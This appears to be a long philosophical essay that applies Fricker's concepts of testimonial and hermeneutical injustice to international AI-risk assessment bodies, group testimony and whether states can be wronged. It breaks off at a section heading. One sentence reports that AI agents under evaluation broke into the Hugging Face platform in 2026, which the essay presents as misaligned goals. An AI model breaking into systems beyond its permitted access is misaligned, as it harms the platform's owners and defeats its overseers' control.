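# Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice in the global assessment of AI risk

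## What are testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, and who assesses AI risk for the world?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. It has two main forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than the evidence warrants. In hermeneutical (meaning "related to interpretation") injustice, people cannot make an important experience understood because the shared vocabulary has no words for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named both forms in the 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, and most later work starts from that account.

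Since 2023, governments have set up international bodies to assess the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The people who work in them decide which evidence to trust and which categories to sort it into, so either kind of injustice could in principle occur there.

### Identity power and the trial of Tom Robinson

Fricker (2007) begins the book's first chapter, *Testimonial Injustice*, by describing social power as a capacity to control what other people do. A traffic warden has this power even on days without fines, because drivers park more carefully when they know they could be fined. Sometimes no particular person exercises the power. For example, members of a poor community may not vote because they have absorbed the idea that people like them are not political.

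Identity power is the part of social power that works through shared ideas of what a woman, a gentleman or a labourer is like. In Fricker's example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Her evidence is that Ripley has Dickie's rings, which Dickie had told her he would never take off. Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion with the remark "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He may mean it kindly. Neither of them has to believe the stereotype for it to silence her, because on Fricker's view it works through the imagination and can influence people against their own beliefs. A hearer may therefore be prejudiced while sincerely denying it.

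Listeners have to rely on some stereotypes, because nobody can investigate every speaker from scratch. A patient who trusts the family doctor, for example, relies on a generalisation about doctors that mostly holds. A stereotype becomes a prejudice when someone holds on to it despite the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells a case that Fricker borrows from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a remote farming community where everyone thinks women are poor at abstract thought, and nothing he meets there contradicts it. He is wrong but hardly to blame. If he still thinks so at university, after studying beside brilliant women, his belief has become a prejudice.

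Prejudice can lead a hearer to believe a speaker less than the evidence of the speaker's reliability supports, which is called a credibility deficit, or more than it supports, which is called a credibility excess. A speaker's accent can produce either one. The effect is usually small, Fricker notes, because hearers have an interest in believing what is true, but even a small deficit can stop a hearer from accepting a claim they would otherwise have accepted.

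The model case of testimonial injustice is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young Black man, Tom Robinson, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been useless since a machinery accident in boyhood. The prosecutor asks Robinson why he used to do chores for her without pay, and he answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her. The white jurors take a Black man's pity for a white girl as a claim to be above her, so they lose what little trust they had in him and convict him.

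Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe Robinson is guilty. Prejudice has shaped how they perceive him as a speaker, so they do not believe him even though the evidence clears him. This is a failure of both reasoning and morals, and it leads to his death when prison guards shoot him in the back, reportedly as he tries to escape.

Fricker draws from this case a definition of the central form of testimonial injustice. A speaker suffers it exactly when a hearer gives them too little credibility because of identity prejudice, meaning prejudice against people of the speaker's social type. Someone whom others doubt only as much as the evidence warrants does not suffer this injustice, and neither does someone whose hearer has made an innocent mistake about their expertise. Credibility excess does not ordinarily count either, though later philosophers have disputed that.

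Some testimonial injustices are milder than the central case. If a scientific journal's referees dogmatically dislike a research method, authors who use it receive less credibility than they deserve. Fricker accepts that this is a testimonial injustice, but an incidental one, because the dislike does not affect those authors in court or in the housing market. Racial prejudice affected Robinson everywhere, which makes the injustice he suffered systematic. The two kinds can be hard to separate in practice, since a committee that distrusts a method may end up rejecting mostly the work of one region.

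The speaker bears the main harm. Treating people as unfit to give knowledge denies them something basic to being a person, and those treated this way often enough may lose confidence in their own minds. The hearer loses too, as when Dickie's father fails to learn who killed his son. The hearer's loss would matter to anyone whose job is to find out about dangers, even if nobody cared about the harm to the speaker.

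### Before "sexual harassment" had a name

A speaker can also fail to be understood because there are no words for their experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who endured unwanted advances at work had no name that linked the incidents and marked them as a wrong. They felt the distress but could not fully explain it, to themselves or to anyone else. They compared experiences in the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement, found the pattern and named it. With the name, they could understand what had happened to them, tell others, and act to stop it.

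The harassers also lacked the concept, but they lost nothing by it. Fricker compares the situation to a country with free health care but no dental cover. Everyone has the same gap in cover, but it hurts only those who cannot afford a dentist. The gap in concepts was unjust, and not just bad luck, because women had played less part than men in forming society's hermeneutical resources, meaning the words, concepts and measures with which it interprets experience. Fricker calls this unequal participation hermeneutical marginalisation.

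According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker defines hermeneutical injustice as what people suffer when society cannot understand an important part of their lives because its shared concepts contain a structural prejudice against people like them. A few pages later in the book, Fricker rewords the cause as hermeneutical marginalisation. This change is useful because a critic no longer has to find a bias inside the concepts themselves and can instead examine who took part in making them, which an outsider can more easily check.

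Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice purely structural, meaning that no individual commits it, unlike the jury's treatment of Robinson. The same person can still suffer both kinds of injustice. Before doctors recognised post-partum depression, a new mother who had it struggled to describe her condition, and her husband and doctor then discounted her halting description because she was a woman. Fricker's remedy begins with the listener, who should consider whether a speaker is struggling because the shared language lacks the right words, and should give the speaker more credit to compensate.

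Others had developed similar ideas before Fricker. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) cites Gayatri Spivak and Patricia Hill Collins. Spivak, a literary theorist, argued in 1988 that elites who speak on behalf of the people they exclude leave those people no way to speak. Collins built a Black feminist theory of knowledge on lived experience and dialogue. Critics fault Fricker for neglecting the Black feminist work, a criticism that Kay and colleagues accept while still using her framework.

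Kay and colleagues open with residents' warnings about the water in Flint, Michigan. In 2013 the city council decided to take the city's water from the polluted Flint River. Residents soon reported that the water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials repeatedly dismissed them. The residents' complaints gained national attention only after academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. Kay and colleagues treat the dismissal as testimonial injustice. But they also report that officials hid an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease to protect reputations, and officials can silence people for that reason without any prejudice. Under Fricker's definition, the dismissal is testimonial injustice only to the extent that officials found residents less credible because of ideas about who they were.

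### Three international bodies

Someone who wants to warn the world about AI has no single office to turn to. Three bodies do most of the international assessment.

The International AI Safety Report surveys the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks are emerging and how well safeguards work. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* states that Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state that these experts had full discretion over the content. An advisory panel gives the chair technical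 feedback. Twenty-nine nations, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico, each nominated a member, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Neither the report nor its panel endorses any policy.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the government offices that test advanced AI. They founded it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), and its first mission statement included helping governments and societies understand the risks. It took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a refocusing on measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada,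 the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Singapore's institute published a companion piece on how to test a whole AI system in realistic use instead of the model alone.

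The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel, reports to every UN member state. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. According to its *FAQ*, the panel covers opportunities as well as risks, excludes military uses and makes no rules. Its members elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 covers seven fields, including the economy, human rights and culture, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel's first thematic brief, published in September, examines how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. In the press release,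 *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio called the break-in a case of misaligned goals in a real system, outside the laboratory.

These bodies differ a good deal in whom they include. Kenya is the testing network's only member from the Global South, a loose political term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The UN Scientific Panel draws on all five UN regions and allows no more than two members of any nationality, but with only forty members, it has no one from most of the UN's 193 member states. Its members serve as individuals, though developing countries had wanted closer ties to governments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Bengio leads or co-leads two of the three bodies. None of this amounts to epistemic injustice, because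 having a seat does not determine whether a country's evidence is believed.

### How the idea reached AI

Philosophers first applied Fricker's concepts to software that classifies people or makes decisions about them. Kay and colleagues survey this work. In one case, a prisoner lost a chance of parole because of a wrong score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He gave his supervisors evidence for his case but stayed in prison. In another, a program that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse came to determine what "addiction" meant in their diagnosis, without a clinician's judgement.

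Kay and colleagues extend the analysis to generative AI, the systems that produce text and images, and name four kinds of injustice:

- Amplified testimonial injustice occurs when a model repeats the prejudices in its training data and people trust the output over those it maligns.
- Manipulative testimonial injustice occurs when people use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group.
- Hermeneutical ignorance is a model's lack of the concepts needed to represent a group's experience.
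- Access injustice arises when AI gives some people worse information than others, for instance because of the language in which they ask.

In the testimonial cases, unlike in Fricker's courtroom example, the speaker's credibility deficit depends on users giving the machine more credibility than is warranted.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, sorts a wider literature into classes. Besides Fricker's two, they include participatory injustice, which bars someone from a practice of inquiry altogether, and contributory injustice, in which hearers refuse concepts they need to understand a contribution. Mollema adds a new class, generative hermeneutical erasure, in which chatbots built on mostly Western text gradually push other ways of making sense of the world out of use. Mollema's example is *okra*, which the Akan people of Ghana understand as what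 gives life to the body. Mollema put four questions about life, motivation, society and fatherhood to ChatGPT in July 2025 and argues that its answers leave out *okra* and related Akan ideas. The answers are evidence of what one system omits by default, but four questions cannot show whether Akan speakers who use it are losing the concepts.

In nearly all of this work, the injustice comes from an AI system or from someone using one. Mollema's abstract also lists the exclusion of the Global South from global AI governance as a source of epistemic injustice, but no class in the taxonomy is specific to that exclusion.

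That exclusion leads to a different question: when people testify about the dangers of AI, whom do the assessors believe, and do they have the concepts to understand what they hear? The assessors here are the scientists who write assessments, the officials who commission them, and the engineers who choose what to test. The speakers are whoever has something to report about the dangers. Many of them live in non-leading states, meaning all the countries that do not host developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

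Two invented cases show how testimonial and hermeneutical injustice might look. In the first, a health ministry in a non-leading state reports that a diagnostic model gives dangerous advice to rural patients. The assessors set the report aside because they think officials in such countries are careless, although they would have accepted the same data from a ministry in a leading state. If they hold to that belief despite contrary evidence, this is testimonial injustice, as with the Alabama jury. In the second, a community finds that an AI system is damaging something it depends on, such as the way its elders settle land disputes. The assessors are willing to listen, but their form only has categories for cyberattack, bioweapons and loss of control, so they can't record the damage as a harm. The community had no part in choosing those categories.

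Both cases stretch Fricker's account from individuals to groups. Marge Sherwood, Tom Robinson and the women who named sexual harassment were all individual people, and a ministry or a community is not obviously a knower in the same sense.

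## Can a group speak as a group and be wrongly disbelieved?

People often treat groups as speakers, as when a company announces its earnings or a health ministry warns that a medical AI system gives dangerous advice. Altanian and El Kassar, in *Epistemic Injustice and Collective Wrongdoing*, hold that groups, as well as their individual members, suffer epistemic injustice. A group can suffer testimonial injustice only if the group itself testifies. If the ministry's warning is only the claim of the official who reads it out, anyone who doubts it out of prejudice wrongs that official and not the ministry.

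### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, argues that the claim belongs to the group. Sometimes all the members make it together, like stranded tourists who spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. Far more often, a group speaks through someone who has the authority to speak for it, which Lackey calls authority-based group assertion. On this account, a group asserts something if and only if the claim falls within a particular domain and a spokesperson meets three conditions:

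- The spokesperson reasonably intends to convey the claim through the content of what they say, write or signal. A company cannot tell the public its name by winking, because it has no reason to expect anyone to understand.
- The spokesperson has the authority to convey information in that domain. Someone whom the tobacco company Philip Morris hires to talk about the safety of smoking does not speak for it about its favourite film.
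- The spokesperson speaks in virtue of that authority. If the same person tells a spouse on holiday that the company ignored evidence of danger, the company has admitted nothing.

Authority here is a matter of fact and need not be legitimate. A group can grant it by vote or contract, but it can also come from tradition or silence. If one protester keeps talking to reporters and the others never object, that protester comes to speak for them. Even rebels who seize power may come to speak for a country. Lupin and Townsend set a stricter test in *Indigenous collective Rights to Consultation and representative Speech*. The group must have authorised the spokesperson, who must speak for it knowingly and willingly. On this test, a ministry that reports harm to a minority that never chose it as a representative may speak for the state but not for that minority.

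To show that the group is the speaker, Lackey imagines that Philip Morris hires an outsider as a spokesperson and explains its official view: smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, someone asks about disease X, which nobody in the company has heard of, and the spokesperson answers that smoking does not cause it. The company has asserted something that none of its members has asserted or even thought about.

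Lackey argues that the group makes the assertion, rather than the spokesperson, because the usual demands on someone who makes a claim do not apply to spokespersons. Speakers should normally have good grounds for what they assert, but a department chair who presents the department's hiring plans to the university does the job well by reflecting the department's view, even without personal grounds for sharing it. Speakers also normally have to answer challenges, but a spokesperson may know little about the group's reasons, so the challenge goes to the group. Individuals can also make assertions through spokespersons. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives the example of Barack Obama, who issued a denial through a spokesman that he had ordered surveillance of any American citizen.

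Leo Townsend, in *Group assertion and group silencing*, adds an argument from retraction. Only whoever made a claim can retract it, so a person cannot retract a claim her sister made. But a company's new spokesperson can retract what the previous one said, which makes sense only if the company made the claim.

Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, argues that Lackey's division of group assertion into two kinds misses some claims that research groups make, and proposes that all group assertions involve exercising authority to assert on the group's behalf. A ministry with an authorised spokesperson counts as a speaker on either view.

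### When the audience does not recognise a claim

Lackey's three conditions all concern the speaker's side. Lackey defends this with an example in which a police chief appoints Jane as spokesperson for a murder investigation, but nearly everyone in the town is sexist and the townspeople refuse to listen to a woman. Lackey quotes Ludwig's view that a spokesperson without the audience's acceptance is like a royal seal that nobody else recognises. On this view, Jane has not spoken for the department. Lackey answers that Jane has, and compares her case to testimonial injustice.

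In Jane's case, the department's statement goes unheard because of prejudice against women, not against the police. An international assessor could likewise doubt a ministry because of its envoy's accent or because of the country that sent the envoy, and only the second prejudice is against the group. As a rough test, the ministry could send a different envoy. If the assessor then believes the same statement, the prejudice was against the first envoy.

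Townsend objects that a speaker can fail in a more basic way than being disbelieved. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that people perform when they speak. Suppose an official tells an international meeting, "This model misses sepsis in infants." Uttering the meaningful sentence is the locutionary act. In saying it, the official also warns the meeting, which is the illocutionary act. If the official persuades hospitals to stop using the model by saying it, that is a perlocutionary act.

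Austin held that a warning succeeds only if the audience hears it and takes it as a warning. This is called uptake, and it does not require belief. Delegates who think the official is mistaken have still given the warning uptake, but those who think the official is only describing local attitudes to medicine have not. Townsend and Townsend (2020) argue in *Consultation, consent, and the silencing of indigenous communities* that official consultations can silence a community at all three levels: it may be unable to speak, its words may not count as the act it intended, or the act may have none of the effects it sought.

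The philosopher Rebecca Kukla describes a related wrong, which Townsend applies to groups. A woman reports that her boss is inappropriately flirtatious, and her hearers take her to be expressing discomfort rather than stating a fact about her workplace. Townsend calls such wrongs linguistic injustice and argues that Lackey's account cannot explain them, because on that account a group has fully succeeded in speaking once an authorised person utters the right words with the right intention.

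Lackey leaves the audience out because people can testify in a diary that nobody reads, or in a courtroom where nobody believes them. And if lying required uptake, a known liar could not lie. Townsend replies that the courtroom and the liar are beside the point, because jurors can recognise testimony as testimony while disbelieving it. That does not address the diary, but Townsend (2021), in *The Epistemology of Collective Testimony*, allows that asserting something needs no audience, whereas telling someone something does. This distinction suggests a way to settle the dispute. A ministry that files a report nobody opens has asserted its findings but has not told or warned anyone. Lackey can therefore be right that assertion needs no audience, even though an audience can stop a group from warning it.

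### The Sarayaku case

Townsend's main example is the Kichwa People of Sarayaku, an Indigenous community in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Ecuador let a private oil company explore their territory without consulting them, and when they resisted, the company tried bribes, intimidation and fraud. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made an unprecedented trip into the rainforest to hear them, and in 2012 it ruled in their favour.

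*Epistemic Injustice and Indigenous Peoples in the Inter-American Human Rights System* (Townsend and Townsend, 2020) examines how the Court received testimony from the Sarayaku community. Sabino Gualinga, the community's spiritual leader, described Sarayaku as a living land, with people beneath the ground who live as people do above it, among towns, lakes and mountains. José Gualinga, its president, testified that the forest gives the community energy vital to its survival and that everything in it is interconnected. Both men were authorised to speak for the community and were explaining why it opposed drilling.

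The Court did not consider whether any of this was true. It concluded that the Sarayaku had a "profound and special relationship" with their territory, which was part of their worldview and their cultural and spiritual identity. But when William Powers, an engineer, described how an oil project would clear vegetation, affect watercourses and erode soil, the Court treated his evidence as claims about the forest itself.

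Fricker distinguishes an informant, who shares knowledge, from a source of information, from which other people extract it. For example, people can infer that a witness is nervous from their shaking hands, whatever the witness says. On Townsend and Townsend's reading, Powers was an informant about the forest, while the Sarayaku were only a source of data about their own culture. They class this as an extreme form of testimonial injustice that Fricker also describes, in which the hearer never considers whether to believe the speaker. Writing alone, Leo Townsend calls the wrong linguistic rather than epistemic because the question of belief never came up. The joint paper treats the two analyses as complementary, and both analyses attribute the failure to a prejudice about who can know facts about the environment.

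Townsend and Townsend find evidence of that prejudice in the text of the judgment, but acknowledge that this evidence is limited. They did not know whether the community's members felt that the Court had heard them, and the community may have been speaking in myth or may not separate myth from description. Townsend finds it patronising to say that the Court did the Sarayaku a kindness because there are no towns under the forest. In Townsend's view, this treats people's claims as unfit for criticism. According to the joint paper, the Court would have committed no epistemic injustice if it had understood the claims and found them false.

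Another explanation, which doesn't require prejudice, is that the Court had to decide whether Ecuador had consulted the community properly and could do so without deciding what lies underground. This explanation works less well for José Gualinga's testimony, because an ecologist could have checked whether the forest's lagoons, trees and mountains depend on one another, and the answer matters to anyone planning to drill there.

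The ruling protects the community's right to be consulted but does not stop Ecuador from licensing oil extraction later. Townsend and Townsend fear that officials will follow the Court's example, recording the Sarayaku's statements as culture and leaving them out of environmental impact assessments. They do not describe a later consultation in which this happened. People who assess AI could do the same by filing a community's report of harm under "public attitudes to technology".

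A separate problem was that the law treated land as property, and some of what communities stood to lose could not be expressed in a property claim. The Court has stretched Article 21 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, to cover land that a community holds in common. But a state may take property for public use if it pays compensation. In a Colombian case, the Court noted that an Afro-descendant community called the land its mother and father. In a US case, the Cherokee representative Ammoneta Sequoyah argued that flooding a valley to build a dam would destroy his knowledge of medicine, because the knowledge was in the ground.

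Townsend and Townsend call this hermeneutical injustice, though it differs from the case of the women who had no name for sexual harassment. These communities understand their relation to the land, and the Court largely understands it too. But what they say has no legal force until someone restates it in terms of property, a concept they had no part in shaping. Fricker's remedy of a more attentive listener would not help much, since the Court was already trying to accommodate them. Townsend and Townsend instead want Indigenous peoples to help form the concepts of international law.

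### What makes a group's word worth believing

Whether assessors believe a ministry less than the evidence warrants depends on what counts as evidence for a group's word. Townsend compares three accounts, using variations on a real case from July 2014, when the Norwegian police announced a credible threat of a terrorist attack within days. The variations apply equally well to a ministry that reports dangerous advice from a diagnostic model.

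One account bases the group's credibility on belief, which in the simplest version means the beliefs of its members. Townsend imagines that the police have one expert judge whether a threat is serious, another whether it is credible and another whether it is imminent. The experts privately disagree but defer to one another, so nobody believes the whole police statement. The public should still believe it, because the procedure is sound. A ministry might have a clinician judge whether the advice is dangerous, a statistician whether the pattern is real, and an engineer whether the model is at fault. If credibility depended on the members' beliefs, assessors could dismiss a carefully produced statement.

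The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen looks to the belief of the group itself, which Townsend interprets as the view its members agree to let stand as theirs. Tollefsen's example is a panel of American geneticists who disagreed about the risks of radiation but negotiated a joint report in 1956. But members can settle on a view for reasons unrelated to its truth. Townsend imagines police who agree that a threat is real in order to avoid budget cuts. A ministry could agree that a foreign model is dangerous in order to protect a domestic company. That would be its sincere view in Tollefsen's sense, but assessors would have no reason to share it.

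Lackey bases credibility on the reliability of the statement. On this account, assessors would ask how the ministry gathered its cases and how often its earlier statements turned out to be true, without needing to ask what anyone there believes. Townsend grants that this is a sound way to gain knowledge, but objects that it leaves out the difference between believing a speaker and merely relying on the speaker's words, as people rely on a thermometer.

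Fricker's later work on group testimony starts from that difference. When a group tells people something, it invites them to take its word and commits itself to being trustworthy. If members of a government committee on food additives take bribes from food companies, they betray the citizens who believed their report. The threat of blame keeps most speakers honest, so hearers may trust them by default. Townsend favours this account. It implies that assessors should start by trusting a ministry that reports to them and stop if they find, say, a commercial motive. If they read a leaked internal memo instead, the ministry would have made no such commitment to them, though they could still learn from the memo.

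Trust by default seems generous towards governments. Townsend concedes that it is an empirical question whether such commitments make speakers honest, and the studies cited in support are about people who promised to take their medicine, buy healthier food or recycle. A government that nobody can punish for a false statement has less to fear from blame. Judging governments by their reliability is therefore safer and makes injustice easier to detect. If two ministries have equally good methods and records, assessors should believe them equally.

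### The reply that only individuals are disbelieved

A critic can accept this talk of groups and still insist that hearers disbelieve only individuals. On this view, the assessors doubt the doctors who recorded the cases, the statistician who analysed them and the official who presented them. Once each of these people gets the credibility they deserve, the ministry has no further complaint. As Lackey reports, Ludwig offers a more careful way to reduce group speech to what individuals do. He holds that a group speaks through a spokesperson only because all its members contribute, at least by accepting the arrangements that give the spokesperson the job. Lackey answers with the example of a police recruit who joins a sexist department to undermine its rules. The recruit is a member of the department but does not accept such arrangements.

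The ministry that divides the work among experts is a harder case for the critic. Nobody in it made the whole claim on their own account, and the official only delivered it. Assessors could give the clinician, the statistician and the engineer the credibility they deserve on their own questions, but reject the conclusion because they assume that ministries in poor countries cannot coordinate experts. If they keep that assumption despite the evidence, they are prejudiced against the organisation, and correcting their view of each individual would not remove that prejudice.

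The critic may still say that a group can make a claim and be unfairly disbelieved without being harmed. The harm Fricker describes is the denial of something basic to being a person, and a ministry is not a person. Lackey's account does not answer this objection, because it explains who is speaking but leaves open whether a state can be wronged. Whether or not the ministry is wronged, the assessors lose its evidence, and hospitals elsewhere may keep using the model.

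## Can a state be wronged as a knower, or only its people?

Suppose a health minister warns an international assessment body that an imported AI system, which advises patients by phone, fails in the national language. It interprets a common phrase for chest pain as indigestion. The ministry tested the system properly, but the assessors dismiss the warning because they assume, even after seeing the data, that governments like this one cannot run a proper test.

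That looks like testimonial injustice. But even if the warning is the state's own claim, the victim could be the state, its citizens or the minister.

### The state as the victim

Only something that can know things can be wronged as a knower. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups qualify. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) summarises their view as the claim that groups literally have attitudes that can't be analysed in terms of their members' attitudes. In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins explains how a group may over time come to hold a view that none of its members holds, because committees, consultations and commands keep its attitudes roughly consistent with one another.

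Wendt (2004) makes a similar case for states in *The state as person in international theory*. Most scholars of international relations, when pressed, call the state a person only in an "as if" sense, as shorthand for what many individuals do. Wendt replies that theories that treat states as persons work so well that it would be a miracle if state personhood referred to nothing real. Individuals' intentions are also a poor substitute for a state's. Members may carry out a policy that none of them wants, for instance to avoid conflict. A state's intention can outlast every person who held it, and no individual can wage a war or impose sanctions alone.

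For Wendt, a full psychological person must act on intentions, be an organism and be conscious. States meet the first condition. They are not quite organisms, though they resemble beehives, which biologists call superorganisms. Wendt argues that they cannot be conscious if everything is physical. A reply to Wendt, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), doubts that any state is ever a perfect corporate agent and considers the idea itself suspect. One ministry may indeed know about a fault in a system while another buys more copies of it. But the minister's warning requires only a ministry that can test a product and reach a conclusion, not a perfectly unified state.

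The ability to know things is not enough to make a state a possible victim. List and Pettit themselves hold, as Collins quotes them, that something is good only if it is good for humans or other sentient beings. They would give groups some legal rights, but fewer than individuals have.

Collins makes the best case for going further. The argument concerns fundamental rights, which are rights justified independently of anyone else's rights or interests. Collins assumes that only beings with feelings have such rights, and argues that a group can acquire feelings through its members. A lecturer who does not privately care about university rankings may still feel humiliated, as a member of staff, when the university drops in them. The humiliation is the university's own if the lecturer feels it within the role, because of the role, while performing the role and while taking up the university's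 point of view. Hunger does not normally qualify, because few jobs require anyone to be hungry. By the same reasoning, a minister who feels humiliated in office when the assessors dismiss the warning is feeling the state's humiliation, and the state has its own claim against gratuitous humiliation.

One objection is that this counts a single feeling twice, as if a group had a second mouth that moved when its spokesperson talked. Collins agrees that there is only one feeling. But humiliation also includes beliefs and concerns, and when those come from the group, Collins attributes the whole emotion to it.

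Even if that is right, it falls short of testimonial injustice. Collins says the argument does not give groups human dignity or equal moral worth, and Fricker's account of the harm depends on something of that sort. A state can also be disbelieved without anyone being humiliated, since the assessors might discard its report without telling anyone. A person discredited behind her back has still suffered testimonial injustice, but on Collins's argument the state would have no complaint.

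Scholars of international relations have shown that governments care how others treat them. *Respect and disrespect in international politics* (2011) argues that respect can be a significant goal for them, alongside material interests. Wolf (2025), in *Status, States, and Moral Sentiments*, presents three case studies in which policymakers were willing to sacrifice some of their country's material interests to resist a relationship they saw as disrespectful. Perceived disrespect made them angrier and more assertive, while respect encouraged openness and trust. Assessors therefore have a practical reason to treat governments with respect, since an insulted ministry may stop reporting. But these findings concern what policymakers feel and do, so they can't establish whether the victim is the state itself, the policymakers, or the people they represent.

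### Claims that belong to the citizens

*Reconhecimento entre estados* ("Recognition between states") observes that people ordinarily assume governments want respect for the communities they represent. Lovett and Riedener's theory in *Group agents and moral status* would explain why a wrong to those communities looks like a wrong to the state.

Organisations seem to have some of the claims that people have and to lack others. Someone who contracts with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme, and then does nothing, seems to wrong the university. But Goldman Sachs has no moral right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil was nothing like killing a person.

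Lovett and Riedener argue that when someone makes a promise to Oxford, the claims that seem to belong to the university actually belong to its current members. People have an interest in taking part in successful group action, because groups can do impressive things that no individual can. Breaking the promise sets back that interest by making the university less able to act. They reject the simpler explanation that the promise was made to somebody who works there, because it still binds after everyone who was there at the signing has left, and nobody could make up for breaking it by restocking the members' private wine collections. The university itself is not conscious, so on their view nothing is good or bad for it and nobody owes it anything.

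The theory's examples include lying to an organisation but not disbelieving one, though it extends easily to that case. Citizens take part in a democratic state by voting, petitioning and protesting, and a state that cannot get a true warning accepted is less able to protect them. The citizens' claim on the assessors would remain if the minister were replaced, and the assessors would meet it by looking at the data again, whatever they said to the minister personally. The theory also separates prejudice from honest doubt, because only legitimate interests count. Assessors have a legitimate interest in keeping unreliable claims out of their findings, but none in protecting a prejudice.

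The theory does not explain why this wrongs the citizens as knowers. If the assessors had carelessly lost the minister's letter, the state would have been just as unable to act, and nobody would call that testimonial injustice. The theory leaves out what the citizens themselves know. Patients noticed that the system misunderstood them, nurses compared cases, and the ministry put the pattern together. Assessors who dismiss the warning because of a stereotype about people in that country also dismiss what the patients and nurses know. This is close to Fricker's original definition, except that the ministry passes on what they know.

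### The delegate

The minister may be the only person the assessors hear, so Fricker's account applies to the minister without being extended. A delegate can also suffer this injustice while representing a powerful country. Women and the History of International Thought's *Epistemic Justice and the Recovery of Privilege* describes Fannie Fern Andrews, one of very few women in the official US delegation to the Peace Conference of 1919. She was rich and white, held a doctorate in international relations, and was an acknowledged expert on the mandate system created by the peace settlement. Yet she could not get her doctoral thesis published, and critics called her book on the mandates too "emotional". Those criticisms concerned her scholarship, not what she said as a delegate, but listeners at a conference can hold the same prejudice about women, however highly they regard the United States.

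The injustice can, however, have victims other than the minister. If the ministry posted an unsigned report, assessors might still stop reading when they reached the country's name. The minister may also know nothing about the tests beyond the engineers' briefing, in which case the assessors are rejecting other people's knowledge.

### Changing the details of the case

The minister might serve a government that nobody elected. Lovett and Riedener hold that the subjects of autocracies mostly lack the claims that citizens of democracies have, because these subjects have little part in what the state does. Officials do have a part, but no legitimate interest in it, since the regime violates the people's right to govern themselves. One objection is that subjects take part by carrying out decisions, as Chinese citizens did when they melted down pots and pans to make steel during the Great Leap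 Forward. Lovett and Riedener answer that taking part is good for people only if they do it willingly, and people who risk reprisals for refusing often take part unwillingly.

That argument implies that dismissing an autocracy's warning would wrong hardly anyone. But the patients noticed the same failures they would have noticed in a democracy, and the assessors ignore them for the same bad reason. Elections affect whether citizens share in the state's warning, not whether they know that the system misunderstood them. A whole population can also take offence on its own account. *Reconceptualizing recognition of states and governments* (2015) argues that policies can convey disrespect for a foreign population's sense of collective identity. Governments can exploit such grievances, as the Nazis did in the paper's example, the perception that the Treaty of Versailles had humiliated Germany.

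Whether a government consulted its people matters more than whether they elected it. If the ministry gathered reports from patients and nurses, it passes on their testimony in its warning. If its engineers only ran test sentences in the capital, the patients have given no testimony. They still lose protection when the assessors dismiss the warning, but the assessors have disbelieved the engineers, so the engineers have the complaint. The people may therefore have a stronger complaint when an unelected government has listened to its clinics than when an elected one has asked nobody. A ministry that ignored patients for years before running its own tests may itself have wronged them before the assessors saw its warning.

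Who has a complaint also depends on the kind of prejudice. If the assessors think that people of the minister's race are careless with facts, their prejudice may apply to the minister, the engineers and most of the patients. These people are likely to face the same prejudice in courtrooms and job interviews, which makes the injustice systematic in Fricker's sense.

Assessors may be prejudiced only against the institutions of poor states, so that they would trust the minister on any other subject but remain convinced that no poor state can test software. This is the best case for calling the state the victim. Even here, though, the assessors dismiss what the engineers and patients know because of the country they belong to.

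Regional prejudice can lead assessors to distrust a ministry because a neighbouring government once exaggerated, and to ignore the ministry's own record. The state might face the same distrust in talks on trade and health, even if its citizens seldom encounter it in their daily lives. An injustice can therefore be systematic for a state's representatives but only occasional for its people.

### Whose experience goes unexplained

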